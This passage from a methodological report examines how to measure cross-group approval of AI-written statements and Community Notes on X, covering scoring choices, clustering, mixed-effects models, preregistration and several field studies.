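| 5 | 2 | 3 |

These ten ratings support several different results.

| Scoring choice | AI statement | Human statement |
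|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Median rating | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum rating | 2 | 3 |
| Comparisons won, tie dropped | 75% | 25% |
| Comparisons won, tie split equally | 70% | 30% |
| "Somewhat agree" or better | 40% | 20% |
| "Agree" or better | 20% | 0% |
| "Somewhat agree" or better, neutral ratings removed | 67% | 33% |

The AI statement has a higher mean rating than the other statement, a lower minimum and the same median. Three of the four raters with a preference prefer it, but only two of all five agree with it even somewhat. Raters 3 and 5 show why a win rate is a poor measure of approval. Rater 3 prefers the AI statement without agreeing with either, and rater 5 dislikes both so strongly that the comparison hardly matters.

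Removing neutral ratings has the largest effect on approval, raising it from 40% to 67%. Removing them could be reasonable if the question is which way people with a view lean, but it is misleading if the claim is that most people approve, because people who gave a neutral rating didn't approve.

Bakker and colleagues counted "somewhat agree" as consent and removed neutral ratings from their formula for it. A group with one rating of 5 and four neutral ratings of 4 therefore shows complete consent, although only one member agrees. They describe unanimous support more strictly, as every participant at least somewhat agreeing. If they used the formula to count unanimous rounds, some of those rounds may include neutral members. The count would also be lower if consent required a plain "agree". Publishing the number of people who gave each rating would settle both points.

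Ties matter most when raters have few options, as with the three ratings on X. Li and Bakker compared the ratings that the same person gave to an AI-written note and a human-written note on the same post. The two ratings were the same in 71.0% of the 21,978 comparisons, while the AI note won 15.8% and the human note 13.2%. The AI's win rate is 54.4% if ties are dropped and 51.3% if they are split equally. The first figure covers only raters who saw a difference, and the second is closer to what would happen if everyone had to choose and indifferent raters picked at random. Readers need all three shares to see that most raters had no preference.

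In the 2022 DeepMind study, the researchers compared group scores and dropped ties. Two groups of whole-number ratings have the same minimum much more often than the same mean, so dropping ties probably affected the minimum more. The win rates for the least satisfied member may therefore rest on fewer rounds than those for the mean.

Testers should also be careful with scores that look like percentages. Stray and colleagues converted their five-point scale to numbers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree") and averaged them. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone was neutral, or that half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, so it doesn't show that half approved.

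To combine the two sides' scores, Stray and colleagues first discard any response that another response beats on one side without doing worse on the other. From the rest, they choose the response with the smallest gap between the sides. If they used the gap alone, a response with 30% approval on each side would beat one with 70% and 62%, even though both sides prefer the second.

### Why 375 answers can count as 208

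Suppose a human mediator misreads a question and writes a statement that misses the point, and all five members of the group prefer the AI statement as a result. Those five preferences have the same cause, so they are weaker evidence about mediators in general than five preferences from five different groups.

In a hypothetical contest, 375 people are split into 75 groups of five. Each person gives one preference, and 56% favour the AI. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 61%, and the AI's lead would be statistically significant.

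Now suppose that answers within a group have a correlation of 0.2. With $n$ people in groups of $m$ and a within-group correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{375}{1+4\times0.2}\approx208$$

The 375 answers are only as informative as 208 independent ones. The interval widens to about 49% to 63%, which includes a tie.

This doesn't overturn the Habermas Machine's real result, which is also 56%. Tessler and colleagues collected repeated judgments from each group and analysed them with a model that allowed for the repetition. The model's prediction was 57.5%, with an interval from 53.5% to 61.4%, which excludes a tie. The correlation of 0.2 in the example is also invented, so a tester should estimate the real one from a pilot.

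The formula also shows that recruiting more groups raises the effective sample more than adding the same number of people to existing groups. In the example, doubling the number of groups to 150 would double the effective sample to 417. Doubling the size of each group to ten would also take 750 people, but would raise the effective sample only to 268 if the correlation stayed the same.

### What a mixed-effects model does

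Grouping is only one source of correlation. A generous rater gives high ratings to everything, and some questions are easy to agree on. A mixed-effects model estimates these patterns along with the difference between the systems. In simplified form, the model that Bakker and colleagues used is

$$y=\beta_0+\beta x+(a_p+b_p x)+(c_q+d_q x)+\text{noise}$$

where $y$ is the rating that person $p$ gives a statement on question $q$, and $x$ is 1 for one system and 0 for the other. The number the tester wants is $\beta$, the average difference between the systems. The term $a_p$ is high for generous raters, and $c_q$ is high for easy questions. The other two terms allow the difference between the systems to vary, because some people may like one system's style more than others do ($b_p$), and one system may be better on some questions than on others ($d_q$).

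Without $d_q$, a tester could collect thousands of ratings on three questions and get a very narrow interval that describes those questions well but might be badly wrong about a fourth. The virtual citizens' assembly had nine questions, so even with 200 participants it provides limited evidence about how the system would do on other topics.

The actual model was ordinal. It estimates where the boundaries between the seven answers lie, so it doesn't assume that the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

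The published formula has no term for the discussion group. This omission may not matter much, because the main evaluation had 106 groups with four rounds each, on up to 300 questions. If the researchers spread the rounds evenly over all 300, most questions went to only one or two groups, and the question terms would account for most of what a group's members had in common. In the assembly, where every group discussed the same questions, a model would need a separate group term.

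A simpler method is to calculate one figure per group, such as the share of members who prefer the AI, and treat each group as a single observation. In the hypothetical contest, this would give the same 49% to 63% interval. The method is easy to check, but it can't separate the effects of people from the effects of questions.

The choice of statistical model can change the size of a result. Li and Bakker estimated the AI notes' advantage among politically central raters on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.104 (standard error 0.009) in a model with terms for each note and rater. It fell to 0.066 (0.004) when they replaced the note terms with terms for each post, and was 0.082 (0.012) in an ordinary regression whose standard errors allowed for correlation within notes and raters. All three estimates clearly favour the AI notes, but the standard error of 0.004 is probably too small, because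 that model has no term for how much raters in general like or dislike a particular note.

### Enough people on the smaller side

A large trial can still include too few people from the minority to measure their approval reliably. Suppose 60% of the minority would approve of a statement, and the tester wants an 80% chance of showing that more than half of them approve, at the usual 5% significance level. That takes about 194 people from the minority. If they make up 29% of participants, as minorities did on average in the main Habermas Machine experiments, the trial needs about 670 people in total. If they make up 10%, it needs about 1,940, and recruiting extra people from the minority is much cheaper than enlarging the whole trial.

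A claim of cross-group approval is harder to prove because it has to hold on every side. If two sides each have an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that both pass is 64%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 254 people per side.

Clustering is less of a problem for the minority's figure than for the overall one, because a group of five usually contributes only one or two minority members. But if all the minority members rate the same statement, the result applies only to that statement, however many people rate it.

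Testers also need to check whether the AI's advantage differs between sides. They should test the difference itself rather than compare the results of separate significance tests on each side. Suppose the AI leads by 8 percentage points on the larger side, with a standard error of 3, and by 5 points on the smaller, with a standard error of 5. Only the first lead is statistically significant, but the difference between the two leads is 3 points with a standard error of 5.8, so there is no good evidence that the sides differ.

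The right test estimates the difference directly by adding an interaction term to the model. Li and Bakker did this for three groups of raters on X. The AI's advantage was 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 among left-leaning ones, but only 0.012 among right-leaning ones. An average over all raters would show a clear advantage and hide how small it was among right-leaning raters.

Testing whether an effect differs between two sides requires a large sample. If the sides are equal in size and the difference is as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Li and Bakker had 108,169 ratings. A trial with a few hundred participants usually cannot rule out an important difference, so its report should give the interval for each side instead of stating that the sides did not differ.

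### Registering the choices

A tester must choose whether approval starts at "somewhat agree" or "agree", whether to keep neutral ratings, and whether to keep inconsistent raters. These choices allow eight different approval figures from one set of answers, or 24 if the tester can also choose among three divides.

Researchers can avoid choosing the most flattering figure by publicly registering their plans before they collect the data. Tessler and colleagues registered the sample sizes, exclusion rules and primary analyses for all their evaluation experiments on the Open Science Framework, a website that keeps dated copies of research plans. This registration makes their main results more credible.

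A registration has to be specific enough that the claim could fail. "We will test whether both parties approve" leaves all 24 options open. A better registration for the speed-limit question might say that the tester will ask 254 members of each party whether they personally agree with the statement, and will count only "agree" and "strongly agree" as approval. The tester would count neutral answers as not approving and drop only people who fail an attention check. The claim would succeed only if the 95% interval for each party lay entirely above 50%.

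The plan should also say when recruitment will stop, since a tester who checks the results every day and stops at the first significant one will find false leads far more than 5% of the time. A fixed budget can serve as a stopping rule, as when Li and Bakker's budget for language models determined how many notes they wrote.

Testers can still analyse results they didn't register, as long as the report labels them exploratory. Li and Bakker labelled their breakdowns by topic and type of post this way. For three outcomes they tested at the level of whole notes, they also used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. A tester who looks for any group that prefers the AI needs such a correction, because each extra group adds another chance of a lucky result. The correction isn't needed if every group must approve, since extra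 groups then only make the claim harder to establish.

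## Checking the result on a live platform

Recruited participants know they are in a study, and some may rate notes according to what they think the researchers expect. On X, volunteers rate notes on real posts, and their ratings determine which notes the public sees. Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an AI note writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and compared its notes with human-written ones.

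### The field study

X supplies AI writers with posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading. In Li and Bakker's system, one language model (Grok-4-fast) searches the web and X for evidence, and another (GPT-5-mini) decides whether the post needs a note and writes it. The system skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. It then checked the links and length of each note it wrote.

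The system uses X's approval predictor only as a filter, so the study tests AI writing and not the selection step. The system seeks broad approval only through its instructions, which call for sources from the left, centre and right, and for a note that people with different viewpoints would find helpful.

The system submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and the other 783 had only an AI note. In total, 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings, or about 2.5 per person. X labels AI-written notes, so the results include any effect of the label.

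Li and Bakker were testing their own writer, which they had spent a month improving. They published its code and prompts. They also have ties to the platform. Bakker and three members of X's Community Notes team were among the co-authors of *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which argued that both people and AI should write notes while people decide which ones to show.

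### Why the measures disagree

The AI notes were less likely than the human notes to appear in public, which is the outcome that matters most to X's users. They did better on several other measures.

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes: reached public display | 13.07% | 18.02% | Yes |
| All notes: judged not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% | Yes |
| All notes: average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 | No |
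| Notes with at least 30 ratings: reached display | 27.9% | 27.0% | No |
| Notes written within an hour of each other: reached display | 21.6% | 22.8% | No |
| Raters who judged every note on a post: average score | 0.21 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Same raters: would have reached display | 2.40% | 1.89% | No |

Timing explains much of the disagreement. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

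Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score even if the raters like it just as much. The penalty in the Community Notes formula pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs ratings to overcome it. If the other terms in the formula stay fixed, a note with $n$ ratings that point to a score of $s$ receives

$$\frac{n}{n+k}\,s$$

where $k$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose $k$ is 10 and two equally good notes both deserve 0.50. With 51 ratings, a note scores 0.42 and passes the usual threshold of 0.40. With 22 ratings, it scores 0.34 and stays hidden. (The value of $k$ is invented, but the penalty works in this direction.)

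Li and Bakker tried three ways of removing this bias. The simplest was to compare only notes with enough ratings, and the gap in display rates disappears among notes with at least 30. But once X displays a note, many more people see it and can rate it, so choosing notes with many ratings partly means choosing successful ones. The comparison also includes posts that had an AI note but no human one. On posts with both, 23.9% of the AI notes with at least 30 ratings were displayed, against 27.0% of the human ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

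Matching notes by when they were written is better, because a note has no ratings at that point. When the two kinds of note were written within an hour of each other, they had similar numbers of ratings (medians of 54 and 57) and similar display rates. But only 190 AI notes had a match. Judging from the published test, the true difference in display rate could be from 8 points in favour of the human notes to 4 points in favour of the AI ones, so this result can't rule out a disadvantage for AI notes as large as the one in the full sample.

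For their main note-level analysis, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so all the notes on a post had the same raters. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. After allowing for differences between posts, the AI notes scored 0.019 higher, which is small compared with a threshold of 0.40.

These data could hardly show an effect on public display, because they include about eight ratings per note and a note generally needs at least ten to be displayed. The order in which people read the notes is also unknown, and it could affect their ratings. Someone who has just learned the facts from a human note may find the AI note redundant, or may find it more convincing because they already know it is right.

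The result also depends on whether each pair of notes or each post counts equally. Li and Bakker compared the platform's own scores for 1,020 pairs of AI and human notes on the same posts. The AI note had the higher score in 52.3% of pairs, but when every post had equal weight, the figure fell to 46.4% (95% confidence interval 42.8% to 50.1%). Posts with many human notes supply many pairs, and some of those notes are likely to be weak. Suppose the AI note scores higher than seven of the eight human notes on one post, but lower than the only human note on each of three others. AI notes then win 64% of the pairs, but their average win rate per post is only 22%. The seven wins make little difference to a reader who will see the best available note, because the eighth human note still scored higher.

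### A platform-wide comparison with the opposite result

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the think tank R Street Institute, analyzes all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. It reports that 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. This appears to contradict the field study.

The difference probably comes mostly from which posts the notes are on. In the field study, human notes on posts that users had flagged were displayed 18.0% of the time, about twice the rate for human notes across the platform. Choosing posts where people want a note could produce a lead like the one R Street Institute found, even if AI and human notes were equally good. Human volunteers also write many notes on cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly leave alone, and 17.6% of the volunteers' notes are on posts they consider not misleading, a type of note AI writers cannot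 submit.

R Street Institute also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes judged helpful among those judged either helpful or not helpful. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. The same calculation would reverse the field study's result, giving about 92% for AI notes and 81% for human notes.

This measure avoids penalising notes that too few people have rated, but it also leaves out notes that X withholds because their support comes mainly from one side, which remain officially undecided however many ratings they have. If a writer submits 100 notes, of which 10 win support from both sides, 2 are unpopular with everyone and 88 please only one side, the verdict success rate is 10 out of 12, or 83%. That rate ignores the 88 one-sided notes, which a test of cross-group approval has to count as failures.

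### The advantage by viewpoint

Individual ratings provide a more direct test than display, because they don't depend on how many other people rated the note. Using X's rating scale from 0 to 1, Li and Bakker estimated how the AI notes' advantage changes with $f$, the rater's position on X's viewpoint line, where negative values lean left and positive values lean right:

$$\text{AI advantage}=0.104-0.087f-0.190f^2$$

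The first number is the advantage among raters at the centre. The second means the advantage is smaller on the right than on the left, and the third means it shrinks towards both ends.

| Rater's position $f$ | Predicted rating of a human note | Predicted rating of an AI note | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.749 | 0.849 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.10 |
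| +0.5 | 0.734 | 0.747 | 0.01 |
| +1.0 | 0.595 | 0.422 | −0.17 |

An advantage of 0.10 is equivalent to one rater in ten changing from "not helpful" to "helpful". The advantage peaks at about 0.11, slightly left of centre, and falls to zero near −1.00 on the left and +0.55 on the right. Beyond +0.55, the model predicts that raters prefer human notes.

The figures at the far ends are less reliable than those in the middle. The researchers fitted a single smooth curve to everyone, so the many ratings near the centre help determine its shape at the extremes. Estimating the advantage separately for raters above +0.55 would check the right-hand end.

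In Li and Bakker's three-group model, the advantage was only 0.012 on the right. The right-leaning group starts at +0.15, so it includes both mild partisans, who seem to prefer AI notes, and committed partisans, who may not.

The AI's results look better as simple averages. For each note, the researchers calculated the percentage of each group that found it helpful, then averaged the percentages across notes.

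| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 points |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 points |

The averages weight every note equally, but notes with many ratings have more influence on the regression's estimate of how the groups differ. The regression also adjusts for some raters being more generous than others. These differences could explain why the advantage of AI notes among right-leaning raters is nearly 6 points in the averages and about 1 in the regression. If the weighting is the reason, AI notes did relatively badly with right-leaning raters on the posts that attracted the most attention.

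Whether this is a cross-group gain depends on the standard. If the standard is approval from the least favourable group, the AI notes did better on average. Right-leaning raters were the least favourable group for both kinds of note, and they preferred the AI notes by 73.1% to 67.5%. But the AI notes also divided people more, with a gap between left and right of more than 6 points, compared with less than 1 point for human notes.

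The results support the claim that AI notes were more popular with left-leaning and neutral raters and at least as popular with right-leaning raters as a group. That is a gain, since no side rated them lower on average. But the results don't support the stronger claim that AI notes do better across the whole political spectrum, because the regression shows no advantage among committed right-leaning raters and suggests a disadvantage.

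The sources that the notes cite may be part of the reason. AI notes cited Reuters 7.7% of the time and the BBC 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for human notes. Posts on X were cited in 18.7% of human notes. People who distrust large news organisations may dislike the AI notes' citations whatever their politics, but Li and Bakker's regression leaves out the second viewpoint dimension that Andreou and Sirivianos found, which could be added without new data.

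The AI notes' greater length and additional links explain little of their overall advantage. The AI notes averaged 35.8 words and the human notes 26.9. Adjusting for length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone lowers the advantage at the centre only from 0.104 to 0.088.

### X's own AI writer

X's Community Writer does choose among drafts by predicted approval, so data from its use could show what this selection adds on a live platform. The September 2026 paper by Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describes a much larger operation than the field study. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using 22% of the ratings.

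The paper also reports that the number of notes newly shown each day has grown by 86.0% since X admitted AI writers. This figure compares the four weeks before 1 September 2025 with the four weeks before 20 September 2026 and covers all writers, human and AI. There was no control group, so the increase also includes the effects of any changes over the year in the number of raters, the news or X's scoring system.

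AI notes may also have replaced some human ones, even though the total has grown. For every 100 notes displayed per day before the launch, 186 are displayed now. If the Community Writer still produces 52% of them, everyone else, including other AI writers, produces about 89, so human output would have fallen by at least 11%. Miller and colleagues argue that AI seems to extend coverage because 42% of posts with a displayed note have no human note. But some of those posts would probably have had a human note if an AI note had not appeared first.

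The Community Writer uses predictions to help select posts and reject drafts, as well as to choose among drafts, so its success can't be credited to the choice among drafts alone. After a note is submitted, another model tracks its ratings and deletes it if it is doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

Deletion alone can make a writer look much more efficient. Suppose a writer submits ten notes. One succeeds with 100 ratings, and the other nine get 50 each, so 18% of the ratings go to the successful note. If the system deletes the nine failures after five ratings each, that share rises to 69%, although the notes are the same. Miller and colleagues report that 29% of ratings of Community Writer notes go to notes that are displayed, compared with 17% for the best human writers. Deletion probably explains part of that gap.

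X could fairly easily measure the effect of choosing drafts. The system would submit a random draft instead of the one with the highest predicted approval on a random half of posts, and leave every other step unchanged. The test would need about 3,800 notes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the display rate from 10% to 12%. The Community Writer submitted notes on roughly 40,000 posts in four weeks, so the experiment would take less than a week. X has already randomised part of the process by allowing a second note from the other writing model on a random 10% of posts.

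X also lets independent developers use the predictor, so they could run the same test, though more slowly. A writer limited to 50 notes a day would need about five months to finish it.

Until someone runs such a test, overall figures for AI notes on X mostly describe a handful of systems. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the online publication Indicator. A change to one of them could shift the average for all AI notes without being evidence about AI writing in general.

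### Notes revised after human feedback

In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then rewrites in response to people's ratings and suggestions. X's system uses real feedback where a consensus-search system uses predictions, so it could be an alternative to predicting approval. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all of these "collaborative notes" up to 5 May, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Two of the University of Washington researchers, Soham De and Martin Saveski, also worked on Supernotes.

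The final versions scored higher than the first ones on average, and notes with more versions improved more. The researchers conclude that feedback makes the notes better. They may well be right, but some improvement would appear even if the rewriting had no effect.

Suppose a draft deserves a score of 0.20, but its first few raters are by chance harsh and it scores 0.05. X's system replaces notes more readily when people have rated them unhelpful, so this draft is likely to be rewritten. A new set of raters would probably score even the original text closer to 0.20. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The lowest-scoring versions improved the most, as we would expect if their low scores were partly due to bad luck, but they also had the most room for real improvement.

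A fair test would randomly split the notes due for revision into two halves, publish the new version of each note in one half, and ask new people to rate the old version of each note in the other. The difference in ratings between the two groups would be the effect of the rewriting. Tessler and colleagues' experiment with withheld critiques had a similar control.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached display, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Even if the 1.8% counts every version separately, at most 3.3% of the posts can have had a successful one. The median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes, so the low rate doesn't show that feedback makes notes worse. Also, 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note, so these posts may have been less visible or harder to check.

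The people who rated these notes had given more ratings than people who rated other Community Notes (an average of 936, compared with 252), and their viewpoints were more polarised. In about 5% of the written suggestions, people objected to any use of AI and gave no advice on the text. Similar objections could have lowered the ratings of the labelled AI notes in the field study, but nobody has measured by how much.

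### Volunteers and the posts they choose

All of these results come from people who signed up to rate notes and then decided which ones to rate. Li and Bakker also had to exclude anyone without enough past ratings for X to estimate their viewpoint. Most X users never rate a note, and they could react differently to AI-written ones.

Even volunteers choose which notes to rate, and this can distort the results. Suppose 60 of 100 people who read a note find it helpful and 40 don't. If half of the first group rate it but only a quarter of the second do, 75% of the ratings will be favourable. This distorts a comparison between AI and human notes only if it affects them unequally. It might, because people who dislike AI may be especially likely to rate an AI note badly or to ignore it.

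The sample of posts is just as selective. Li and Bakker's system wrote a note only when it judged that a post was misleading and that it had enough evidence. Of the posts it skipped for lack of evidence, 45.1% later received a human note, and 12.2% received one that the platform displayed. During the same three months, people wrote notes on 119,526 posts that the system never annotated, compared with 814 that had both human and AI notes. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the AI would do on most of the posts that people choose to correct.

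Even on the posts it chose, the AI sometimes corrected jokes and opinions. When people gave reasons for an unfavourable rating, an average of 36.6% said the AI note was not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. An experiment in which people choose between two notes would miss this problem, because they can't choose to have no note.

A survey could fill some of these gaps. The tester would show recruited X users from both parties a random sample of submitted AI and human notes, including ones that hardly anyone rated. Each participant would see a post with one note or none, then say whether the post needed a note and whether any note shown was helpful. This survey would update the 2022 one by Wojcik and colleagues, which predates AI-written notes.
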